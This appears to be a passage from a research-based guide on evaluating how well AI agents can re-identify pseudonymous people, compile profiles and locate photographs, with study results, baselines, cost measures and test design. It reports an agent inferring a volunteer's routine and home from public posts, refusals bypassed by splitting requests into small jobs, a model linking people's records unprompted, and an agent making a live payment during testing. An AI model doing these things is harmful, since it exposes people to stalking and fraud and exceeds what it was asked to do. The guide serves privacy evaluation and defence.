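In March 2026 Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. They gave each agent 1,000 subscribers' records and a few altered ratings from one subscriber, with dates off by up to 21 days. The agents had no web access and only a plain description of the task. Given two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the original method, depending on a setting.

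Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored just 53.3% on the same task, and its results varied widely between samples. It often left several candidates unresolved in cases where GPT-5 used weak hints to choose one. With eight ratings, both models and the 2008 program were right more than 97% of the time, so a language model was not clearly better than the older program for data already in columns. However, the agents needed only ordinary instructions, while someone had to design the program.

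The same team gave a Gemini agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, leaving out any in which people had looked up their own names. The agent worked from places, jobs and unusual interests, and the researchers confirmed ten identities against public records. They had picked histories with many such clues, so the one-in-four success rate does not apply to AOL users in general.

Results were poorer on ordinary conversations. The agent identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names removed. The researchers could confirm that it was right because the chats came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. Lermen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues, in which models re-identified many people from Wikipedia text but even the best struggled with anonymised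 court rulings. These results agree with the earlier research on health records, since an agent cannot use clues that a careful editor has removed.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether a model would identify people when nobody had asked it to. They invented pairs of tables with ten people in each and exactly one person in both, then gave the model requests such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 14 to 16 of every 20 such tasks, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in at most five. When the user explicitly asked for a match, GPT-5 linked the records in 16 to 18 of every 20 tasks.

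An evaluator who tests only hostile requests would miss the unprompted matches. But the tables were tiny, and the model already had both. On the open web, an agent doing an ordinary analysis would have to find the second source.

### Building a profile from a name

The tests described so far tried to identify the author of a piece of writing. In *Profiling for Pennies*, published in May 2026, Chen and colleagues instead started with a person's name and employer and measured how much more an agent could find out about them. The subjects were 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, all first authors at a recent computer-science conference. The team manually checked every fact the systems returned.

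The researchers compared models without web access, models with search, commercial research agents, human experts and an agent they had built themselves. The table shows selected results as averages per person.

| Method | Facts | Correct | Time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no search | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds | 10% |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds | 0% |
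| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% | 4.6 minutes | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning | 16.9 | 3.8% | 37 seconds | 0% |
| Chen's agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5.3 minutes | 30% |
| Chen's agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 20.9 minutes | 3% |
| Chen's agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 13.5 minutes | 3% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18.2 minutes | – |

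Without search, the models found almost nothing correct. This was partly because three of the five models refused at least 70% of the requests. But DeepSeek V3 answered every request and GPT-4o nearly every one, and neither got a single fact right. They had not memorised these people, so the facts the agents found later came from search. The result might be different for celebrities, who appear far more often in training data.

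Search alone was not enough to profile people either. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning produced 16.9 facts per person, of which fewer than one was correct. The same model produced about 89 correct facts inside Chen's agent, which checks whether each page is about the right person before using it. A tester who tried only the first setup would have concluded that Gemini could hardly profile anyone.

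The experts' reports were short but contained no errors. The Gemini version of the agent took slightly longer than the experts and reported nearly six times as many correct facts, along with about seven incorrect ones. The GPT-4o version was more than three times as fast as the experts. Chen and colleagues describe their agent as over 90% accurate, finishing within ten minutes and costing less than $3, but no single version met all three criteria in this study. They calculated the $3 figure for the Gemini version, which took about 21 minutes.

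Counting facts is also a crude way to measure harm, because a conference paper counts as much as a home address. Achievements and online accounts were the largest share of what the agent found, much of it on university and academic sites. Academics publish far more about themselves than most people do, and Chen's team chose them as a worst case.

A second study used 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who checked the findings about themselves. With GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 67.8 facts in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% as accurate. GPT-4.1 had scored 79.2% on the researchers, but different people judged the answers, so the difference does not show that ordinary people are easier to profile. This study is better evidence about the public because the subjects knew whether the findings were true and were not all academics.

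One volunteer's case is a clear example of aggregation. The agent followed a link from the person's homepage to a public social-media account about hobbies. It combined posts from cafés near work in one city, weekend posts from another city, and reviews of expensive restaurants in both to infer the person's weekly travel routine, the location of the family home and their approximate wealth. No single post contained any of these details, and the volunteer confirmed that they were accurate.

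Refusals depended less on the model than on how the request reached it. Google's research product, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to profile any of the 30 researchers, but the same model inside Chen's agent declined only 3% of the time. Chen's team then instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, but this had almost no effect because the agent passes the model one small job at a time, and each looks like ordinary reading or note-taking.

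Ko and colleagues had much more success with a similar instruction, which cut explicit matching of a named target to 2% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude 4.5. The instruction also lowered task completion scores, from 0.99 to 0.45 for Claude and from 0.87 to 0.82 for GPT-5. Each model in their test was given the whole request. A low refusal rate inside an agent may therefore mean only that the model was never shown what the user wanted.

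### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even if it contains no text. According to Mireshghallah and Li, people began uploading photographs of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT in April 2025, and it often identified the locations. These people were using two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) wrote in their system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a release) that the models could crop images and search the web as they reasoned.

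Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested how precisely AI models could locate 500 photographs the team had taken in California. The set included private homes and more than 100 scenes posed to resemble what people share online. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the limit California law uses for sensitive location data. Reasoning models were this precise on their first guess in 11.6% of cases, about twice as often as non-experts recruited online. GPT-5 reached 22% with three guesses.

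A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre. If 3,000 people live there, and the photograph shows the subject's own neighbourhood, a correct guess supplies

log₂(340,000,000 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 16.8 bits,

slightly more than a ZIP code. An agent would still need other clues to find the person. The models also did worst on the pictures that the researchers considered most sensitive, such as a recognisable person at home.

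How accurately AI models can locate a photograph depends strongly on the type of photograph. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social-media posts. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), a test of nine models including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, no model named the right street more than 9% of the time, although the best got the city right in about half of the single-view cases. Tests that use street-level mapping images may therefore underestimate how well a model can locate a holiday photo, though neither kind of picture is likely to yield an address reliably.

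### Older models and a small literature

All of these results come from outdated models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 Reddit test, is almost four years old. GPT-4.1, which profiled Chen's volunteers, came out 20 months ago, and GPT-5, which Ko's and Luo's teams used in their tests, came out 16 months ago. Lermen's matching system used GPT-5.2, which is a year old, along with Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Neither Li nor Lermen's team named the model behind their web agents, so nobody can repeat those tests exactly.

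Newer models would probably find more. In the matching test, giving the same model more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. In 2023, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 66% on the Reddit profiles, compared with 51% for the smallest. Refusal rates are harder to predict for newer models, since developers can change them with any release.

Developers' own documents may contain newer figures, but a description of safety training is not a test result. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) describes new safety data made specifically for browsing, used to train an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Chen's refusal figures do not show how well that training works, because the research agents in their comparison came from other companies.

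There is also little academic research on the subject. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy that Mireshghallah and Li sorted, only 0.2%, or two or three papers, dealt with gathering scattered public facts about a person. In one of their own examples, a ChatGPT research query found the name of somebody's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

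The 0.2% figure covers machine learning in general at eight leading conferences, not only work on language models. A model sorted the papers, and it agreed with a human reader on 96% of a sample of 50. A 4% error rate would put about 50 of the 1,322 papers in the wrong category, many times the number counted under aggregation. The count ends before the 2026 experiments by Li, Lermen, Ko and Chen.

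## Setting the baseline and separating search from knowledge

Most experiments on AI agents so far have used a guessed baseline or none. To measure the baseline, an evaluator has to decide whose work to time, which tools that person may use, and which year the tools should come from.

### Who is searching, and with what

Several kinds of people might want to find out who wrote Marram's posts about gambling. A curious acquaintance has a search engine and a free evening. A private investigator has practice and subscriptions to paid databases, and a gang of blackmailers has staff, money and a long list of accounts. The same agent might let the acquaintance do something new, save the investigator an afternoon, and greatly increase the number of people the gang blackmails, so an average across all three would not describe the agent's effect for any of them.

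*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from an explicit threat model, which describes the actor, motive and resources, and basing the definition of uplift on it. Success for a former partner might mean one correct name within a month, and for the gang it might mean 50 correct names for $1,000.

Results from cybersecurity suggest that measured uplift depends on the choice of actor. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. On the easiest of three practice attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the trial's estimates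 could be due to chance, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a team that recruited only technical people would have reported very little uplift.

Evaluators should also check who the "experts" in a comparison were. In the profiling study by Chen and colleagues, the experts were three doctoral students in computer science, and their targets were other computer scientists. The students knew where academics publish, but they were not professional investigators, who might have used paid records and looked for different things.

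People in the control group, who work without the model, should have whatever a real searcher could lawfully buy. If they are restricted to free search engines, they will take longer to find an address that a people-search site sells for $2, and the comparison will overstate the agent's advantage. One fair rule is to match the budgets. If each attempt with the agent costs $4, each control participant gets $4 per target to spend on listings. A private investigator in the control group should also have the paid databases, with a share of the subscription counted as a cost.

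### A baseline from 2021 or from last year

The choice of year can reverse the verdict. Suppose, with invented prices, that an evaluator is testing a new agent this year:

| Method | Cost per correct name | Names for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator with the tools of 2021 | $300 | 3 |
| Last year's agent | $3 | 333 |
| New agent | $2 | 500 |

Compared with 2021, the new agent cuts the price 150-fold and raises the number of victims a gang can afford to target from three to 500, making mass use affordable. But the gang could already afford 333 with last year's agent, so an evaluator using that agent as the baseline would find that the price had fallen by a third and would probably report no new capability.

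The 2021 baseline shows how much protection people have lost to AI in total. It also stays useful for longer than a comparison with last year's model, which soon goes out of date, because evaluators can reuse results from people who had no AI as long as the test cases stay the same. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial. Four new frontier models came out during that trial, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher helped to run it.

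The recent baseline suits a developer deciding about one release, because the developer controls only what that release adds. Lermen and colleagues reasoned this way when they decided to publish, judging that their paper added little risk because anyone moderately sophisticated could already do the same with available models. Yet their main conclusion, that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms, is based on comparing AI with human investigators. The two positions are compatible, because AI may already have removed that protection, in which case one more paper would make little difference.

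A recent baseline is weaker if it relies on models that developers could still restrict. METR points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts after a trial finds a problem, but not on a release it cannot roll back. If last year's agent runs only on a company's servers, that company partly controls whether it stays available, so a rival should not treat its availability as fixed. Models that people have already downloaded belong in the baseline because developers can no longer restrict them.

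The 2021 baseline is hard to apply in practice because nobody can restore the web of 2021. Hong's team used firewalls to block chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines display. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their control group use the plain "Web" tab in Google. Both control groups were still searching the web of 2025, where a people-search site may have added or dropped a listing since 2021. Their baseline was therefore today's web without AI, and an evaluator who uses the same method should describe it that way.

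The best solution is to run three groups: one with no AI, one with last year's model and one with the new model. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but that most of the costs of such trials are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

### The two-by-two design

A model can help a searcher by supplying information from its training or by making the web easier to search. To separate the two, an evaluator can form four groups by varying access to the model and to web search independently. In this invented example, each group gets the posts from 100 accounts like Marram's and has two hours per account.

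| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 named | 20 named |
| Person with the model | 5 named | 60 named |

Without web search, people have only the posts and their own memory, and they name nobody. The model raises this to five. That comparison isolates what the model knows, including what it can infer from the posts. With web search, the model raises the number from 20 to 60. This gain of 40 is the model's full help to somebody who can search, so it may include some help from knowledge. The part that depends on search is

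(60 − 20) − (5 − 0) = 35.

A model's own knowledge may contribute almost nothing for people who are not famous, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested models without search. Memory is harder to rule out when the test uses old public posts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory cannot explain all of their results, because the results improved with more reasoning. Running the same agent with its search tool switched off would test this more directly.

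The 35 additional names may also reflect both time saved and a new ability. To find out, the evaluator lets the group with only web search continue past two hours. If that group reaches 60 names after ten hours, the model has made the search about five times faster. If it gets stuck at 30, the model is finding people the group would not have found however long it searched, and the evaluator should report that separately.

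### What the biology trials compared

The most thorough comparisons of this kind are in biology, where researchers worry that AI could help people build weapons. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, for which teams at RAND wrote attack plans and experts scored them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published the same month, describes a trial in which individuals answered research questions. Romero-Severson's and Hong's teams later ran randomised trials in laboratories, while Zhang's team gave novices biology questions and programming tasks on a computer.

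| Trial | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams and three extra ones, with or without a model | No clear difference; no plan was viable |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students; internet only, or internet and GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; either could be chance |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Five novices with internet only, five with internet and AI | One and three finished at the first attempt; too few people to draw a conclusion |
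| Hong and colleagues | 76 novices with internet only, 77 with internet and AI | 6.6% and 5.2% completed the main tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with internet only or with AI | Accuracy of about 5% and 17% |

GPT-4 could not browse the web in the OpenAI trial, so participants did all the searching themselves. The trial therefore measured what the model's knowledge added for people who could already search. It could not show whether searching takes less effort with a model's help, and its finding that GPT-4 saved no time does not apply to agents that search. An evaluator can add a similar group to a new trial, in which participants can search but the model cannot. Any further gain in a group whose model can also search is the value of having the model do the searching.

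OpenAI also gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The experts gained more than the students, but this may be due as much to the model version as to the experts' training. A people-finding trial should use the same version for everyone, preferably one that rarely refuses.

The RAND study had a different problem. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary on a discussion forum, quotes the finding that the experts rated every plan between "untenable and problematic". If every plan fails, a large saving in search effort can leave the final score unchanged. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study from that January as conclusive. One limitation is that the two are hard to compare, because RAND tested groups of three and OpenAI tested individuals.

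Low success rates also weakened the largest laboratory trial. Hong's team had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the main tasks, and experts and forecasters had predicted 12.0%, but only 6.6% did, so the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On one task, the internet-only group did much better than expected. Experts therefore misjudged the baseline in both directions, and this is a reason to distrust unmeasured claims that a human investigator would need "hours" to name somebody.

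Zhang and colleagues found by far the largest effect. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4-fold. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The AI group could use a research tool that searched the web and wrote reports, so this trial comes closest to testing a search agent.

The study also came close to testing search on its own in one task, where the researchers gave every participant the published paper they needed. The advantage from AI disappeared, with average scores of 0.582 for the internet-only group and 0.534 for the group with AI. Zhang's team suggests this was because participants no longer had to find the literature, only interpret it. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task and some models refused to help. But the method is useful for evaluating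 people-finding. An evaluator could give both groups a folder containing the race results, the concert programme and 50 irrelevant pages. If the model's advantage vanishes, its main contribution was finding the pages, but if the advantage remains, the model was also better at connecting the information in them.

### Deadlines and paid participants

A time limit can create a difference between the groups or hide one. If people without the model need ten hours to catch up, a two-hour test shows a gain of 40 names and a ten-hour test shows none. If the agent needs ten minutes and the limit is five, both groups would name nobody.

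The effect of time differed between the trials. OpenAI allowed five hours, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, so the limit probably had little effect. Zhang's team recorded people's best answers at intervals for up to 13 hours. On most tasks, scores kept rising for people with AI but barely changed for the internet-only group. Stopping early would have hidden part of the gain from AI, and more time would not have let the internet-only group catch up.

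Romero-Severson's team found that too many people in the internet-only group could finish the task, especially since staff helped anyone who got stuck. They suggest adding obstacles to future trials, such as a shorter time limit. This would make a small trial more sensitive, but it would also create an artificial difference between the groups unless real attackers face the same deadline. Liam Youens spent about six weeks buying information about Amy Boyer, and a two-hour test would badly underestimate what someone that persistent can do without AI. A short limit is appropriate when the victim will soon move on.

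Speed needs its own measurement. In the cybersecurity trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helps slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, they lower the AI group's average speed and make the time saved look smaller than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by recording when each participant succeeds or quits.

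An internet-only group shows how far a willing person gets with free sources in a given time, but not how many people would be willing. Hong's team paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and most people on Zhang's written tasks were hourly-paid staff. Someone who earns money by searching has little reason to stop, whereas a curious acquaintance may give up on Marram after 20 minutes. Practical obscurity depends heavily on people giving up. An evaluator could instead pay a fixed fee for each correct name, let participants quit whenever they like, and compare how many persist with and without the agent.

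These control groups also don't show what a searcher could get from other people. Hong's participants could read forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A real searcher can hire an investigator, so the baseline should include that price. The trials also gave each person a few tasks at most, so they show little about how much effort it would take to work through 500 targets.

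Laboratory trials probably understate how much someone trying to find a person would gain from faster search. Much of the difficulty in Hong's trial came from the manual skill it required, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Finding the owner of an account requires no manual skill, so faster search should affect the result more directly.

### The cost of a correct identification

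A price per attempt makes an unreliable agent look cheap. A better measure is the cost per correct identification:

total spending on all attempts ÷ number of correct identifications.

Lermen and colleagues' agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 per attempt. That is about 1.5 attempts per correct name, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. The price depends on the targets. The agent named only nine of the 36 Reddit users who discussed their careers, which comes to $4 to $16 per correct name.

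The human figure needs the same treatment. Take an invented investigator who charges $50 an hour, spends five hours on each case and succeeds in eight cases out of ten:

$250 ÷ 0.8 = $312.50 per correct identification.

On these assumptions, the agent is between 52 and 209 times cheaper. But 25 of the 251 names it gave were wrong, and the searcher cannot tell which without checking them all. At an hour per name, checking would cost $12,550 and raise the agent's total to between $57 and $62 per correct identification, making it only about five times cheaper. At ten minutes per name, the total would be $11 to $15, and the agent would be 20 to 30 times cheaper. The time needed to check a name therefore matters much more than whether an attempt costs $1 or $4, yet nobody has measured it.

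### Per person or per fact

Chen's study timed students and agents on the same targets, so the two can be compared directly. The students took 18.2 minutes per profile, which comes to about $15 at an assumed $50 an hour. The agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3, and the table uses $3 as its price.

| Unit | Students | Agent | Students ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person profiled | $15.20 | $3 | 5.1 |
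| Cost per correct fact | 99 cents | 3.4 cents | 29 |
| Time per person profiled | 18.2 minutes | 20.9 minutes | 0.87 |
| Time per correct fact | 71 seconds | 14 seconds | 5.1 |

Depending on the unit, the agent is slightly slower than a human, five times cheaper, or nearly thirty times cheaper. Under Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule, it would count as harmless when measured per person but not when measured per fact.

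The unit of cost should match what the searcher wants. A stalker who needs a home address gains little from another fact about the victim's publications, so the right measure is cost per profile containing the correct address. Someone writing a convincing fraudulent message might use dozens of small facts, so cost per fact is more relevant.

The prices are uncertain too. The agent processed about 565,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per person. At the prices Chen and colleagues quote, these would cost $2.83 if the model wrote them all and 35 cents if it only read them. Agents usually read far more than they write, so the real cost was probably well below $3, and the saving per person could be as much as 43-fold. The saving also depends on the wage. At $15 an hour, the students' profile would cost $4.56, only about one and a half times as much as an agent at $3.

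### Costs that published prices leave out

The price of running a model is easy to look up, which is probably why researchers report it. Several other costs can be larger:

- **Set-up.** If building an agent takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, the first correct name costs more than $2,000. Compared with the investigator at $312.50, the agent pays for itself only at the seventh correct name, even without any checking. Lermen's team, however, simply gave existing agents a summary of each profile, so a searcher who does the same may have almost no set-up cost.
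- **Checking.** Chen's team checked about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool. If a user spent a minute on each of the 96 facts in a Gemini profile, the checking would cost $80 and the whole profile $83. The agent would then cost over five times as much as a student per person, and about the same per correct fact.
- **Failed attempts.** All 338 Hacker News users had a LinkedIn page to find. If only half of a searcher's targets had one, and attempts on the others cost the same, each correct name would cost $3 to $12. Refusals also take time. In the cybersecurity trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.
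- **Accounts and access.** A searcher may need a model subscription, fees for search tools, membership of the sites where the target posts, and a new account if a company closes the old one. These costs hardly matter to someone with a single target. For someone with thousands of targets, they may decide whether the search is affordable, because companies can limit how much each account does.

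## Building, running and scoring a test of an OSINT agent

The evaluator has now named an actor, a harm and a baseline. The test also needs tasks that this actor would want done, targets whose identities the evaluator already knows, and an environment where the agent can search without hurting anyone.

### Choosing the tasks

| Task | What the agent receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a named person's details | A name and an employer | Facts such as a home address or a weekly routine |
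| Name the person behind an account | The account's posts | One person, or nobody |
| Link two accounts | Posts from one account | The same person's other account, or none |
| Locate a photograph | An image | A place, scored by distance |
| List people who share a trait | A trait and an area | Everyone who has it and nobody else |

Which task to test depends on the actor. A former partner knows the victim's name and wants an address, while a blackmailer starts with an account and wants a name. Someone who wants to read what a colleague writes under a pseudonym needs two accounts linked. Results on one task may not carry over to another, because an agent that works well from 900 posts may do badly with a single photograph.

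Researchers have paid least attention to compiling lists of people. Lermen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both gave their agents one person or account at a time. A list poses a different danger because the searcher needs no particular victim in mind. For example, a blackmailer could ask for everyone in a county who has written about a gambling problem. Compiling lists is also hard to score on the open web, where nobody knows how many people the complete list should contain.

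The tester should define what counts as a right answer before the first run. A name that forty people share identifies nobody unless the agent adds an employer or a town. A stalker needs a street and a house number, but a town may be enough for someone narrowing down a list. The test set should also include some harmless requests, to catch unprompted matches like those Ko and colleagues saw.

### Four sources of known answers

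People who hide their identity do not usually confirm it for researchers. Testers have four ways round this problem.

| Source | Realism | Main bias | Risk to real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-linked accounts with the links removed | Real posts, real web | The owners were not trying to hide | Moderate, because they have not agreed to take part |
| One user's history split in two | Real posts, artificial separation | Only active users qualify, and the halves are alike | Low, because the test produces no names |
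| Consenting volunteers | Real people, real web | Small groups of people willing to be searched | Moderate, because relatives and colleagues have not agreed |
| Invented people on a closed copy of the web | Depends on who writes the pages | Clues may be too neat or too plentiful | Very low |

**Self-linked accounts** are the easiest to collect in large numbers. The tester removes the link between an account and its owner's real name, then checks whether the agent can restore it. Lermen and colleagues decided what else to remove by considering what a web search for each detail would find. They deleted anything that led straight to the owner, including code repositories, and replaced the names of projects the owner had founded with general descriptions. They kept colleagues' names because searching for those finds the colleagues rather than the owner.

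That rule applies to each detail separately, but a university, a colleague and an unusual hobby may together identify someone as surely as a web address does. Whoever edits the posts therefore decides how hard the test is, and should publish the editing rules. The original account is also still online with its link in place, so an agent that finds it can read the answer there. Wen and Li took their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions, and they removed every search result from that forum before the agent saw it.

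**Splitting one user's history** makes the correct match certain, because both halves come from the same account. In one of their tests, Lermen and colleagues discarded a year of comments between the halves so that the same news would not come up in both. They also required at least three years of activity and 100 comments on each side, so the result is weak evidence about someone who posts only twenty times. A person who opens a second account to hide may also write about quite different things there. Split histories can test whether an agent links accounts, but not whether it would find a name.

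**Volunteers** can check facts about themselves that no researcher could verify. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, had an analyst research ten consenting people by hand, and each person then corrected the findings. The corrected list became the answer key for an agent that started with only a name. Chen's volunteers checked whatever the agent had found about them, which measures precision but not recall because it doesn't show what the agent missed. Lin's method measures both, but only for facts that the analyst or the volunteer thought of. A tester can combine the two methods by preparing the key first, then asking the volunteer about anything the agent finds that isn't in it.

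Difficulty recruiting participants limits this approach. Lin and colleagues found fewer participants than they had hoped because people worried about how the team would collect and combine their data. The paper describes its subjects both as volunteers and as members of the research team. Developers who test an agent on themselves may have tuned it, even unintentionally, to the kinds of pages they appear on.

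**Invented people** let the tester write all the evidence, including Marram's posts, the race results and the concert programme, and then hide or remove one page at a time. No model can have memorised her. It is hard to make the invented web as messy as the real one, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to build realistic data of this kind for deanonymisation.

Wen and Li took facts about 822 real people from public web pages and had a model write a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work. Thirty people then tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But an interview can sound real and still contain an unrealistic number of clues to the person's identity. The model mentioned or hinted at about half of the facts it was given. The best agents identified about 48% of these subjects,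 whereas Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of the 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released, or 3.4%. Some of the gap arises because nobody has the answers for the real interviews. The rest is probably because the fictional interviews had richer clues and better-known subjects.

Testers also introduce bias when they keep only the cases that an agent has already solved. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) used only the Anthropic interviews for which an earlier attack had produced a verifiable identification. This is a reasonable way to test whether rewriting a transcript protects its speaker, but it would be a poor way to measure an agent's recall because it leaves out the hard cases. If the number of identifiable people is unknown, testers should report a count of confirmed matches rather than a success rate, as Ko and colleagues did for the AOL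 search logs.

The test also needs targets the agent cannot identify, since a real searcher will have many. On a closed copy of the web, the tester can delete the only page that names the target. On the live web, the tester can create a fictitious account, so any name the agent gives is wrong.

No single source is good enough. A sensible plan uses invented people to measure false identifications and the effect of each clue, self-linked accounts to provide a large sample, and a small group of volunteers to check whether the results hold for real people.

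### Consent, bystanders and storage

Testers should explain in the consent form that the main risk comes from the finished profile, even if every page in it is public, as Lin and colleagues do. They also list the kinds of sources the agent will use, warn that the team may keep some of the evidence, and let participants withdraw at any time before the final analysis. They excluded private accounts, leaked data, paywalled pages and data brokers. These limits protect the volunteers but make the agent look weaker, because a stalker can buy a broker's listing. If the test concerns an actor who would use brokers, testers should ask volunteers for separate permission to include them.

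The owners of self-linked accounts have not agreed to take part in the test. Lermen and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and did not try to unmask any truly pseudonymous account on Hacker News or Reddit. An ethics board should also look closely at tests that mix real people with invented text. If someone leaked one of Wen and Li's interviews, a reader who identified the subject might believe the person had really made those remarks.

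A volunteer can't consent for a spouse or a colleague, yet a good profile will include both. Wen and Li removed the names of everyone mentioned in their interviews, including collaborators and co-authors. This protects bystanders but also makes the task harder, since a colleague's name is often a strong clue. When an agent needs such names to do the task, the tester can record that the agent found a relative and then delete the relative's details.

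Wrong answers can also implicate bystanders. If an agent searching the live web matches an invented gambler to a real person, the test logs will contain a false accusation against that person. Testers should replace the person's name with a code as soon as they have scored the answer, and should never contact the person to check it.

Nobody can audit the score without the pages an agent read, but storing those pages together creates the kind of profile whose risks the test is meant to measure. Lin and colleagues kept the raw evidence and thought that this had put some participants off. With more time, they would have used stricter encryption, separated the evidence from the finished reports, and explained more clearly how participants could review or delete what the team held. Chen and colleagues kept images and documents on restricted servers and removed embedded data, such as the coordinates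 of where a photograph was taken. Testers should also check what the model's developer and the search company keep, because every query about a volunteer goes to both. A fixed deletion date in the consent form is easier to enforce than a promise to keep the data only as long as necessary.

After the test, volunteers should see what the agent found. Three-quarters of Chen's volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent, and the team helped participants get pages taken down.

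The publication should leave out names, chains of evidence and anything that would let a reader run the attack. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, prompts, code and datasets, while Ko and colleagues described the kinds of clues that had identified AOL users but not the individual chains of evidence. Withholding this material prevents others from repeating the work. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the model's exact version, the dates, the editing rules and the full counts, none of which would help a stalker much. They can share the rest privately with another evaluator.

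### Live web or frozen copy

On the live web, the agent faces the same clutter, missing pages and search rankings as a real user's agent. But the tester can't control these, and two runs a month apart may differ because a page has vanished. A frozen copy, a saved collection of pages with its own search tool, gives every model the same material. It also makes the task easier unless the tester adds thousands of irrelevant pages and people with similar names.

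An agent tested on live services may also take actions with real consequences. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on routine office work such as processing refunds and booking flights. The testers ran most services locally to prevent irreversible actions, but used live services for a few tasks. In one run, an agent pressed the payment button on a booking site, never saw a confirmation, and still entered two flights in a real Google calendar. An OSINT agent that behaved like this might message a target's sister or join a private group. Testers should therefore make its tools read-only, with no way to log in, fill in forms or send messages.

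To compare models fairly, testers should give them the same search engine. Wen and Li ran all their models on one search service, which returned up to 15 pages per search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* used OpenAI's search for GPT models and other services for Gemini, so a difference between those attackers could come from the search engine rather than the model. That setup is closer to what customers get, so it suits a test of finished products.

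Wen and Li limited the agent to ten searches, but a real searcher may allow a hundred. The tester should therefore run part of the sample with a much larger budget and report whether recall is still rising. The tester should also count attempts that run out of budget as failures. In the Singapore pipeline, Baek and colleagues left out 17 of 180 runs on one set of tasks because the agent had not finished in time. A searcher who pays for each attempt would have paid for those runs and got nothing from them.

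### Testing the model and testing the product

An evaluation should measure the model's full ability separately from what an ordinary customer can get from the product. To measure full ability, the tester needs a version of the model that rarely refuses, like the one OpenAI uses to evaluate its tracked risks, and enough time to improve the agent's instructions. Usually only the developer can supply such a version, so an outside evaluator without one should report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

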